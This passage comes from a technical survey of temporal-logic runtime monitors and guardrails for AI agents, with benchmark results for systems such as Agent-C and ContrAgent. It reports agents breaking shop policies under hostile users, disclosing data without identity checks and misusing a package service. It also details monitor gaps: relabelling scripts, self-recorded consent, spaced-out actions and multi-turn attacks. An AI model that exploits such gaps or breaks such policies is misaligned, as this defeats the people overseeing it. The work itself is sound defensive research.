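approvals expire after 24 hours, and the monitor can drop the older rows. If people approve one new file per minute, the table has about 1,440 rows at any time. Without the window, it would have 43,200 after 30 days and would keep growing. The window doesn't limit the number of approvals within a day, so a sudden flood of them can still fill the memory.

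Expiring approvals make the file rule safer, but a time window can also weaken a rule. Basin and colleagues use a rule that limits each customer's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. In their sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, for a total of $11,000, but MonPoly reports nothing because the withdrawals are 40 days apart. A thief can avoid detection by spacing out withdrawals in the same way. According to *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model*, a 2026 survey of intrusion detection, nobody yet knows whether rules with a limited view of the past are enough to describe realistic attacks.

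A monitor can also discard values that no longer matter. *BDDs on the run* describes how DejaVu does this automatically. For example, the single-use rule treats a file whose approval has been used up the same as a file that never had one, so the monitor can stop tracking it.

In a project with Google, Basin and others split a log of more than 26 billion events from two years into slices and ran MonPoly on each. This approach would suit the file rule well, since events about one file don't affect the verdict for another.

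### Names and objects

The variable *x* stands for a string in the log, not the file that the string names. If a person approves "report.txt" and the agent deletes "./report.txt", the monitor raises a false alarm. With a Windows junction, the monitor misses a violation. The agent deletes an approved folder and, with it, files that belong to another folder, but the log contains only one event with one approved name. A command with a wildcard can also delete a thousand files in a single event.

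The labeller therefore has to work out which files a call will affect before the call runs. A rule can leave part of this work to another program. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) gives the rule that an Android app must not text numbers outside the user's contacts. The number comes from the event, and a program looks it up in the current contact list. A similar program could resolve a file path to its actual location on disk. If a script chooses its targets as it runs, though, there may be nothing to resolve in advance.

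### Early verdicts

When events carry data, a monitor cannot always give its final verdict as early as the six-step construction does for LTL. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach prove that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of their first-order logic, whether a finite trace is a bad prefix. A monitor can still be sound, meaning that its final verdicts are always correct, but it will miss some bad prefixes. Their monitor is sound and starts a new submonitor for each value to which a rule applies.

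This limitation does not affect the file rule, because each violation is visible in the current event. Looking ahead matters when two requirements come into conflict before either has visibly failed. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys concert tickets and must always bookmark the cheapest suitable ticket it has seen. It must also end up with ticket 123, which costs €100. Once the agent bookmarks a ticket for €95, it can never meet both requirements. A monitor that looks ahead reports this immediately, while one that examines only the past reports it at the end of the run.

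Looking ahead is impossible in general even when the data are just numbers with simple arithmetic. Gianola and colleagues identify four classes of rules for which it can be done:

- rules that look things up in a read-only database without arithmetic, if chains of lookups cannot loop back to the same type of object
- rules of this kind that also compare numbers but never add them
- rules over data in which a finite set of variables gives rise to only a limited number of distinct terms
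- rules that depend on a limited number of earlier steps

The ticket rule belongs to the class with comparisons. The agent may have to compare a new price with one from any number of steps ago, so the rule does not have a limited view of the past. The method suits a ticket with a fixed price better than a file whose contents and owner can change, because it assumes that facts about an object never change once the monitor has seen it.

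### Measuring how close a signal comes to a violation

A rule about continuous signals mentions only finitely many thresholds, so a monitor can check it using propositions such as "the deviation exceeds 30 feet". R2U2 works this way. But such a proposition doesn't show how close the signal came to the threshold.

Signal temporal logic keeps this information in the margin that Lindemann and colleagues predict, also called the *robustness score*, which is negative if the signal breaks the rule. The condition "the deviation *d* is at most 40 feet" has the score 40 − *d*, and the score of a whole rule follows from the scores of its conditions:

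- "not" changes the sign
- "and" takes the smaller score, and "or" takes the larger
- "always" takes the lowest score in its time interval
- "eventually" takes the highest score in its time interval

Take an aircraft that rolls along a runway for five seconds. It must stay within 40 feet of the centre line. If the deviation exceeds 30 feet at any time in the first two seconds, it must also fall to 20 feet or less within the three seconds that follow:

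G[0,5] (*d* ≤ 40) ∧ G[0,2] (*d* > 30 → F[0,3] *d* ≤ 20)

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so the score of the second bracketed part is the larger of 30 − *d* and the highest value that 20 − *d* reaches within three seconds.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation *d* | 10 | 25 | 34 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
| 40 − *d* | 30 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 28 |
| 30 − *d* | 20 | 5 | −4 | | | |
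| Best 20 − *d* within three seconds | 10 | 2 | 8 | | | |
| Larger of the last two rows | 20 | 5 | 8 | | | |

The 40-foot limit has a score of 6 feet, the lowest number in its row. The other requirement has a score of 5 feet, and the whole rule takes the lower of the two scores, which is 5 feet. The verdict would therefore be the same if every reading were wrong by less than 5 feet. If the true deviations were all 6 feet larger, the aircraft would be at 31 feet after one second and still at 24 feet three seconds later, which breaks the rule. Second 1 determines the rule's score, even though the deviation was still under 30 feet then and peaked at 34 feet a second later.

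A score that combines feet and degrees means little until someone decides how many degrees count as much as a foot. The monitor also has no information about what happens between readings. Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, warns that a tool that evaluates rules only at sampling times can miss violations between them. His tool, Reelay, treats a signal as keeping its last reported value until the next message and evaluates the rule over the whole interval. This helps with signals that change in steps, but the monitor still misses a spike that the sensor never reported. Reelay handles both signals and first-order rules, though it cannot yet calculate robustness scores for rules with quantifiers such as ∀*x*.

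### Shields that output numbers

A shield for a continuous controller must find a safe number, and it cannot store a table with a row for every possible input. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) compute shields for rules whose basic conditions come from a mathematical theory such as integer arithmetic. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this.

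In their running example, the environment chooses an integer *x* at each step and the controller answers with an integer *y*. If *x* is below 10, the next *y* must be greater than 9. If *x* is 10 or more, the current *y* must be at most *x*. The shield's construction reduces this to a problem with finitely many cases:

1. Replace the conditions *x* < 10, *y* > 9 and *y* ≤ *x* with three propositions.
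2. Determine which combinations of truth values the controller can bring about for each *x*. If *x* ≥ 10, for instance, no *y* can be both at most 9 and greater than *x*. The integers fall into only three groups, which are *x* < 9, *x* = 9 and *x* ≥ 10.
3. Add these dependencies to the rule. The result is an ordinary LTL formula, and an existing tool can compute its winning region.
4. At runtime, translate *x* and the proposed *y* into truth values. If the winning region does not allow them, choose a combination that it does allow and find a number *y* that fits.

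Suppose *x* was 5 at the last step and is 12 now. The shield must ensure that *y* is greater than 9 and at most 12. If a neural network proposes 15, the shield can output 12, the nearest permitted value. In Rodríguez and colleagues' method, engineers can specify which permitted value is best.

The method works only for theories in which a computer can carry out step 2, which requires deciding whether statements of the form "for some *x*, the controller can achieve these combinations and no others" are true. Algorithms can do this for linear integer arithmetic. If rules can multiply integer variables by each other, no algorithm can decide all such statements.

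The amount of computation required is another limit. With *n* conditions, there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of combinations. Three conditions give 256 sets, only three of which can occur in the example, and five conditions give more than four billion.

Each condition also refers to values at a single moment, so a rule that compares two moments, such as "the speed may rise by at most 2 per step", does not fit this form directly. Such comparisons can also make the monitoring problem of Gianola and colleagues unsolvable, which is why a limited view of the past helps there.

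### Things the labeller has no name for

A variable can stand for a new file but not for a new kind of event. MonPoly still needs a finite set of event names, and a rule about *delete*(*x*) does not apply when an agent overwrites *x* with blanks. Similarly, a network trained to classify objects as cars or pedestrians has to assign a deer to one of those two classes.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) point out in *Outside the Box* that training doesn't teach a network to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor can't rely on low confidence scores to detect them. Their monitor examines the network's hidden layers instead. It records the range of values each monitored neuron produced during training. These ranges together form a box, and the monitor flags any input that produces a value outside it.

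Suppose training images of pedestrians gave values between 0.2 and 0.9 at one neuron and between 0.8 and 1.4 at another. An image that the network classifies as a pedestrian with values 0.6 and 2.3 lies outside the box, so the monitor raises a warning. The check is very fast because it needs only two comparisons per neuron.

Ordinary inputs can also fall outside the box. With 1,000 training inputs, a new input from the same source has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum at a given neuron, if no two values are equal. With 100 independent neurons, about 18% of ordinary inputs would trigger a warning. With 100,000 training inputs, the rate falls to 0.2%, which would still trigger a warning in about a third of harmless 200-step runs. These figures are lower if the neurons' values tend to move together. Engineers can also widen the ranges to reduce false warnings, but the monitor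 then misses more of the inputs that really are new.

A box also contains combinations that never occurred in training. If two neurons were always both low or both high, an input with one low and one high value still lies inside the box. Several smaller boxes would fit the data more closely. More fundamentally, engineers can measure false warnings on familiar inputs, but they have no sample of everything unfamiliar. They therefore cannot put an upper limit on the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses.

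In 2021, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger proposed a method called active monitoring, in which the monitor sends some inputs to a person to label, and both the network and the monitor adapt to the new classes. The alphabet of possible events therefore grows while the system is in use.

A program can easily recognise a new tool name in a call by comparing it with a list, but new uses of familiar tools are much harder to recognise. OpenAI's models turned a service for software packages into a message board, and that service would have been on any such list.

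### What to do with an unrecognised event

Suppose an agent requests an action that the labeller doesn't recognise, and a gate can hold the action. The action is in fact a deletion that nobody approved. The gate can permit it, block it or ask a person.

| Policy | What happens to the file | What the monitor records | Does it catch the bad prefix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | The agent deletes it | *other* | No |
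| Block | It survives | No completed action | The bad prefix never occurs |
| Ask | It depends on the answer | The person's label | Yes, if the answer is right |

*Permitting* the action means that a violation may not raise an alarm. Recording the event as unknown instead of *other* has an effect like a gap in the log, because the event could have been an approval of any file. A later deletion then proves a violation of the file rule only if the approval database rules out that the event approved the deleted file. Even then, the monitor misses deletions among the unrecognised calls.

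*Blocking* preserves the guarantee for the actions that take effect. Formally, it adds the safety rule G ¬*unknown* to the others. But it also interrupts work. If an agent makes 1,800 calls per hour and the labeller fails to recognise 1% of them, 18 calls per hour fail, most of them probably harmless. Blocking also cannot prevent events outside the system's control, such as a deer appearing on the road. In that case the car needs a fallback, such as slowing down, that is safe whatever the object is. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, study enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them, as a fallback requires.

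*Asking* a person turns the unknown event into a known one, but the guarantee then depends on the person's answer. In the same example, the person would get a question every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Someone who has approved 17 harmless calls in the past hour may not look closely at the next one.

All three policies apply only to events that the system recognises as unfamiliar. If it mistakes one new action in ten for a familiar harmless one, that action is allowed no matter which policy the engineers chose. A new action can also get through after a person correctly approves a script. If the labeller adds the script's name to the list of harmless calls, the agent can change the script's contents and run it again under the same name. The label should therefore apply only to the exact contents that the person saw.

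## How are temporal rules enforced on language-model agents?

A gate that enforces a temporal rule does four things for each tool call. A test case from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, shows all four. A user named Sofia Li tells a shop's agent that she wants to return a digital camera. The agent is about to call *get_order_details* with the order number she gave, but it has not checked who she is.

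1. *Write the rule.* The shop's policy tells the agent to confirm the user's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before any other task. A person or a model turns this into a formal rule: every call for an order's details needs an earlier, successful lookup of the customer who owns the order.
2. *Label the call.* A program reads the tool's name and the order number from the call, and asks the shop's database who owns the order.
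3. *Check the history.* The monitor searches the trace for a lookup that returned this owner and finds none.
4. *Respond.* The system can allow the call, block it, ask a person, or substitute another action. Here it should block the call, so that the agent looks up the customer first.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's calls against a written policy, on this case. DynaGuard allowed the call, and the agent disclosed the order details to a user it had not identified.

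Formal methods can make the third step reliable. The first two are harder, and the main designs differ in how they handle them.

### Rules about a single call

In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun describe a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of checks and a response. A rule for the file agent could read:

- trigger: the agent is about to run a command
- check: the command is destructive
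- enforce: ask the user

When the trigger occurs and every check returns "true", AgentSpec carries out the response. It can stop the task, ask the user, run a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it is about to break and let it choose a different action. For example, one driving rule runs a predefined action that sets new minimum distances for following, yielding and overtaking if the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres.

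The checks receive the proposed action and the current state. As Kekatos and colleagues point out, rules of this type don't take earlier calls into account. The rule above doesn't need to, because it applies to each deletion separately. For the rule about order details, a programmer would have to write code to store the successful lookup, as with Cedar's permission rules.

AgentSpec guarantees only that the response follows when the checks return "true". The checks are ordinary Python functions, and nobody proves them correct. For example, a check that searches a program for the command *rm* misses a script that deletes files through one of Python's own functions.

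In March 2025, Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions for coding agents. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 programs they did not flag, 58 lacked the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules caught 91%. The researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless. On SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household tasks, an agent without AgentSpec carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, and with AgentSpec it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in these benchmarks, so the results show how well such rules catch known risks.

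VeriGuard, from researchers at Google, replaces the unproved checks with proved ones. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write a policy function in Python, together with the conditions the function must meet. A tool called Nagini then tries to prove the statement

{*precondition*} *policy* {*postcondition*},

which means that whenever the precondition holds before the function runs, the function finishes and the postcondition holds afterwards. If the proof fails, the model receives the verifier's error report and revises the code. The process stops when the proof succeeds or after a fixed number of rounds.

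Suppose a hospital's agent answers questions from patient databases, and each staff member may use only some of the databases. The policy function takes the person's role and a list of the databases needed to answer the question. Its postcondition is that it permits the question only if the role has access to every database on the list. A successful proof covers all possible roles and lists, which no set of tests could do.

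At runtime, however, a second language model, the labeller, reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. If the labeller overlooks one of the databases, the function permits a forbidden question, although the proof is still valid. The proof does not limit the labeller's error rate. A model also generates the postcondition. A postcondition that is too weak is easy to prove, and the resulting function may permit almost anything.

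The policy function evaluates a single proposed action, so any fact about the past must be passed to it as an argument. The model that fills in the arguments may then also have to reconstruct the history.

### Checking the history with a solver

Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, keeps the history itself. Each entry in its trace records a tool's name, its arguments, its output and selected facts about the state of the tools, such as who owns an order. The rules use first-order logic, so they can have variables for orders and users. In simplified form, the rule for Sofia Li's case is

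∀*t* (*get_order_details*(*o*) at step *t* → ∃*t*′ < *t* (*find_user* at step *t*′ returned the owner of *o*)).

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and asks a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, whether

*trace so far* ∧ *rule*

can be true of some complete session. If so, the call goes ahead. In the example, the proposed call is the first one in the trace. The rule demands an earlier lookup, and no continuation can supply one, so the solver finds no solution and Agent-C rejects the call. This is the same test that the three-valued monitor applies when it decides whether a trace is a bad prefix.

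No algorithm can determine, for every first-order formula, whether a solution exists, and the solver times out after two minutes. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver confirms that a solution exists, so it rejects the call if the solver times out.

Agent-C then needs a different call from the model. If it has access to the model's probabilities for each next token, it can return to the start of the rejected call and generate another from there. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so for their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. In tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, restarting from the rejected call used up to 40% fewer input tokens and up to 54% fewer output tokens than resending the prompt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error and makes no call.

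Some rules require a later action, such as closing every file the agent opens. After an *open*, the closing call could still come, so Agent-C lets the agent continue. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end event to the trace and runs the solver again. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error, but Agent-C cannot force the agent to close the file.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after adding any tool call that Agent-C returns. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses its calls, so the result also holds when the model is under attack.

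The proof depends on the facts in the trace. Most of these are dependable because they come from tool names, arguments and database queries. The tool developers write the queries, and the proof assumes that they are correct and that no other process changes the data in the meantime. The user's consent is less dependable. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called *action_confirmed*, which only records the user's approval in the trace. Because the agent calls this tool, a rule that requires consent is satisfied even if the agent misread the user's answer or never asked. An approval record that the agent cannot write to would close this gap.

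### What 100% conformance means

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues reported that Agent-C raised conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent never breaks the policy, from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The starting figures are averages over 199 tasks: 165 ordinary ones from τ-bench and 34 in which the user tries to make the agent break a rule.

| Tasks | Number | GPT-5 without Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C |
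|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, ordinary | 115 | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| Airline, ordinary | 50 | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| Retail, hostile user | 17 | 70.6% | 23.5% |
| Airline, hostile user | 17 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| All | 199 | 83.7% | 77.4% |

With Agent-C, both models reached 100% in every row. In one retail task, a customer demands a PayPal refund for a purchase made by credit card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, even though its instructions contained the rule against it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

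With Agent-C, both models also completed slightly more tasks within the rules than before, so this conformance did not come from refusing everything. Checking increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds without a guard to 480 seconds.

Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on three Qwen3 models. Average conformance was 38% without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. They translated the policies into AgentSpec's language themselves, so some of the difference between AgentSpec and Agent-C may be due to how they used AgentSpec.

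The theorem implies the 100% compliance score. If Agent-C accepts only calls that comply with the written rules, and the score measures compliance with those rules, any lower score would have revealed a bug. The experiment is good evidence that the program works and that the tasks remain feasible under the rules, but it provides little evidence about whether the rules are the right ones.

The identity rule, for instance, accepts an email address as proof of identity because the shop's original policy did. Anyone who knows a customer's email address can therefore read that customer's orders, and the agent still scores 100%.

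Translating a policy into a formal rule can omit part of it, as the refund rule shows. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the user's account. The version in Agent-C's language requires the payment method to match the original or have a name containing "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the formula doesn't check whose gift card it is. A refund to someone else's card would satisfy the formula and go through unless the refund tool or another rule stopped it.

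The 0% harm rate that Kamath and colleagues report for Agent-C has a similar limit. They counted a run as harmful if the agent both broke the policy and completed a sequence of calls they had listed as malicious for that task.

### Contracts for a whole session

A solver is a heavy tool for rules that a small automaton can check. In September 2026, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, presented ContrAgent, which compiles each rule into a deterministic automaton before the agent runs. The rules use a version of LTL for finite traces, and the propositions are simple tests on a call and on stored data about the session:

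- the agent calls a certain tool
- an argument or a result matches a pattern
- the caller has a certain permission
- the agent has called a tool at most *N* times

A call's arguments can take infinitely many values, but each test returns only true or false, so the automaton has a finite alphabet.

Each rule is a *contract* with an assumption, which describes what the environment must provide, and a guarantee, which describes what the agent must do in return. For refunds, the assumption could be that the shop's policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee could be that the agent makes refunds only after approval and within the authorised limit. If the service returns invalid data, ContrAgent still blocks the call, but it records a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent, which helps the engineer who has to repair the system.

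At runtime, ContrAgent blocks a call only if it would permanently violate an assumption or a guarantee. A duty that the agent can still fulfil, such as notifying the customer after a refund, stays open and counts as a violation if the session ends before the agent fulfils it. In LTL over infinite traces, a monitor can never reach a verdict on such a rule, but the end of a session settles it. The same automata can also score recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues prove that blocking and scoring agree on violations whenever the guarantee is a safety property and the assumption holds.

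ContrAgent assigns labels without using a language model, so the same session always gets the same verdict. Errors still occur, but they are repeatable, which helps with debugging. For example, a test for approval that searches the user's message for the word "approved" will always accept "not approved".

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with language-model judges, trained classifiers and other guardrails on four benchmarks. They describe its accuracy as competitive and its delay per call as orders of magnitude shorter. This is a strong case for using automata when simple tests can express the rules, because a judge that is no more accurate takes far longer and may give a different verdict on the same input.

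### Rules about conversations

Some rules concern what people and models say, so a monitor can't check them by reading tool names or arguments. An attacker can also spread a forbidden request over many messages that each look innocent. *SpecGuard* (2026), which proposes temporal monitoring against such attacks, observes that guard models usually classify one message at a time. Even when they receive the whole conversation, their verdicts don't refer to the order of the turns.

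TemporalGuard, which Cohen and colleagues presented in 2026, addresses this with past-time LTL. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on checking an agent's plan before it runs, TemporalGuard enforces rules on the conversation up to the current moment. As *SoK* describes, it first translates each message into propositions. A rule for a bank's assistant might be

G(*discloses balance* → P *user identified*),

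which has the same form as the file rule. Once each message has its labels, the monitor's verdict is certain to be correct for those labels.

But the labels are now much harder to get right. A user who says "I already gave your colleague my password" mentions identification without providing it. One false label of *user identified* lets the agent reveal the balance for the rest of the conversation, just as a false *approve* turns off the monitor for the file rule.

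One could instead show a language model the whole conversation and ask whether it breaks the rule. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested how well models can judge the order of events, using random sequences of sentences such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". Labelling these sentences is trivial, so any errors had to come from the reasoning about time. Because the events were random, the models couldn't use experience to guess what would come next, as they might with an invoice and a payment. The researchers varied, among other things, how far apart the relevant events were. They conclude that checks of temporal patterns should not rely on the models alone but also use formal monitors.

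This result supports TemporalGuard's design, in which the labeller interprets messages and a formal monitor tracks their order, but it doesn't make the labels more reliable.

### Predicting a violation

All these systems intervene only when a call or message would break a rule, which is sometimes too late to be useful. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes in the garden, it has not broken the rule, but it may no longer be able to get back in time.

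In *ProbGuard* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe a monitor that estimates this kind of risk from earlier runs:

1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The program counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in recorded runs. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps that began with it in the kitchen and the stove off, which gives a probability of about 17%.
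3. These probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. From it, the program calculates the probability that the agent stays safe from each state onwards.
4. At runtime, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ.

To avoid treating a rare move as impossible, the program can add one to the count of every move that experts consider possible. Suppose the agent left the kitchen with the stove on 50 times. It came back and finished safely 43 times, and it broke the rule 7 times. With two possible outcomes, the estimate of staying safe is

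(43 + 1) / (50 + 2) ≈ 0.85.

With θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent leaves. It can stop the agent, or add the rule, the current state and the estimated risk to the agent's prompt as a warning, which the agent may ignore.

In tests of ProbGuard on SafeAgentBench, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and small model, 40.6% of runs were unsafe without a monitor. Warnings at θ = 0.9 reduced this to 14.1%. Stopping the agent reduced it to 2.6% but also prevented most tasks from being completed.

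They also tested it on Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model, in seven traffic scenarios that end in a violation. A separate set of safe runs showed how often the monitor raised false alarms:

| Threshold θ | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

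ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation, but at the only threshold without false alarms, the warning in one scenario came a hundredth of a second before the violation, too late for any car to react. The earliest warning came almost 39 seconds ahead, at a threshold that also raised an alarm on every safe run, so an alarm at that threshold can't distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

ProbGuard formally guarantees that, given enough recorded runs, its estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. The researchers used 30, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their experiments, as they acknowledge. Even with enough runs, an estimate of 0.9 could mean a true value of 0.8.

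The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant about the past. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after a phone call, and no fact records phone calls, the estimates are wrong no matter how many runs they are based on. The labeller must also extract these facts correctly from the robot's observations. A model update can invalidate both the probabilities and a labeller's error rates.

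### When the rule itself is wrong

Each of these systems needs someone to write the intended rule in a form that a program can check. Most people who know what an agent should do can't write temporal logic. They could have a language model translate the rule, but the resulting formula may look right and express a different rule.

Dantas and colleagues, whose review covers work published up to May 2026, call specification the field's bottleneck. They cite an early benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The models usually produced well-formed PDDL, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, so a syntax checker would have accepted many of the wrong ones. Translation into temporal logic could fail in the same way, but these figures don't estimate today's error rate, because PDDL is a different language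 and newer models may do much better.

Wang and colleagues give concrete examples from early 2025, when they had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. The rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented five of eight traffic violations. For the household tasks, the researchers report a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, which means that nearly all the blocked actions were risky but the rules missed more than a quarter of the risky ones. The errors went in both directions:

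- A rule against deleting critical configuration files covered only the files and folders that the prompt had mentioned.
- A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant.
- A rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle full of wine.
- A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

Kamath and colleagues got a better result in a more recent test, in which they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate τ-bench's retail policy into Agent-C's language. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same results as with the handwritten rules, though Claude's rules included some unnecessary checks. The test used only ordinary customers, who did not attempt fraud, so a rule that failed to forbid a certain fraud would have scored as well as a correct one.

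People make such mistakes too, partly because the rule languages can be confusing. In Agent-C, *Before(read, open)* means that *open* must come before *read*. Longer sequences are even harder to express correctly. Suppose an agent must identify the customer, then get consent, then make a refund. The obvious translation combines two rules, one requiring consent before every refund and the other requiring identification before every consent. The second rule applies even when no refund is involved, so it also stops the agent from recording an unidentified customer's consent to a newsletter. Kamath and colleagues warn that combining rules of this type can have this effect.

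Several systems try to catch bad rules before they cause harm. VeriGuard asks the user about ambiguities in the request, or has a program pick the most plausible reading when no user is available. ContrAgent checks whether each contract can be fulfilled and whether contracts conflict. For example, it would detect the conflict between a rule that requires a message after each refund and a rule that forbids all messages. This check does not catch rules that are consistent but wrong.

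Testing rules on short example traces can find those errors. For each rule, people who know the policy describe in plain words a few sessions it should allow and a few it should forbid, and engineers run the monitor on them. For the refund rule, one forbidden session with a refund to someone else's gift card would have revealed the missing condition.

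## How much harm do agent monitors catch, and at what cost?

A good agent monitor has a high detection rate (the share of harmful runs that trigger an alarm) and a low benign firing rate (the share of harmless runs that do). If the monitor can also block calls, its effect on the agent's work matters too, because blocking every call would stop every attack but also keep the agent from doing its work.

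### Five rules on recorded runs

In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues measured both rates for temporal rules. They replayed three public collections of agent runs through MonPoly without changing the tool:

- *AgentDojo* tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The main analysis uses runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, with 123 harmless runs and 6,680 attacked ones. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of these.
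- *STAC* contains only attacks, 483 in all.
- *R-Judge* contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe records of agents at work.

Like the file rule, the five rules require an agent to have approval before it destroys data, switches off a protection, moves money, sends information out, or changes the settings of a device or system.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
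| STAC | 71.8% | none available |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

Detection is low on R-Judge because the harm in most of its unsafe records comes from what the agent writes, such as bad advice or private information, and no rule about types of action can detect that.

The AgentDojo average combines very different results from its four simulated workplaces. In the bank, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because attackers and customers both want to move money. In the travel agency, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Across the 22 models whose runs AgentDojo provides, the share flagged ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% for successful attacks and from 16.7% to 34.8% for harmless runs.

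### Temporal rules without a history

Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules that depend on earlier events in a run, but the recorded runs contain almost none of those events. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. Without *approve* events, the five rules become plain bans, and a list of forbidden tool names would have given the same verdicts.

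STAC's users do take part in the conversation, but only three of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. None of the three collections records when events happened, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test a rule under which approvals expire. On one of these logs, MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after the user's consent but reported the same export as a violation when it was made 48 hours after consent. This shows that the logic can express such rules, but not how many real attacks they would catch.

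Only collections of attacks have this gap. τ-bench's policies require the agent to ask before it changes anything, and the user gives permission before such a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench has no attack labels, so it cannot be used to measure a detection rate. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would allow a proper test of the approval rules.

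### Rules about payees and recipients

AgentDojo does record some useful history, such as the results of earlier lookups. Consider two runs in the bank in which the agent reads the inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier that appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The calls have the same names in the same order, so a rule about types of action must treat the two runs alike. A rule with a variable for the payee can tell them apart:

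G ∀*p* (*transfer*(*p*) → P *known_payee*(*p*))

A similar rule for the simulated office flags an email only if its recipient has not appeared earlier in a directory field, such as a meeting's participant list.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bank: any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Bank: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any message or file sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
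| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In the bank, the payee rule removed almost half of the false alarms and lost about a ninth of the detections. However, these results are for GPT-4o alone, and its drop in false alarms from 44% to 24% is a drop from 11 to 6 of only 25 runs. The median reduction across all 22 models was 8 percentage points, so GPT-4o's 20 points are unusually good. The improvement also shrinks when the other generic rules stay on, because many harmless runs trigger one of them anyway. With both refined rules in the full set, the share of harmless runs that triggered any rule, across all four workplaces and all models, fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%.

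### Labels and timing

The keyword labeller put 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools (87%) in exactly the right class. When Kekatos and colleagues repeated the replay using the hand labels for those tools, detection on AgentDojo rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 29.3% to 43.9%. Better labels made the monitor worse at telling attacks from ordinary work because the rules are too broad, and the labeller's mistakes had masked some of their false alarms.

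The headline figures also include corrections that the researchers made to the labeller after the first replay. Before them, the detection rate was 61.6% and the benign firing rate was 31.7%.

An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes early enough. In the successful AgentDojo attacks:

- 52.4% had an alarm before the final harmful call
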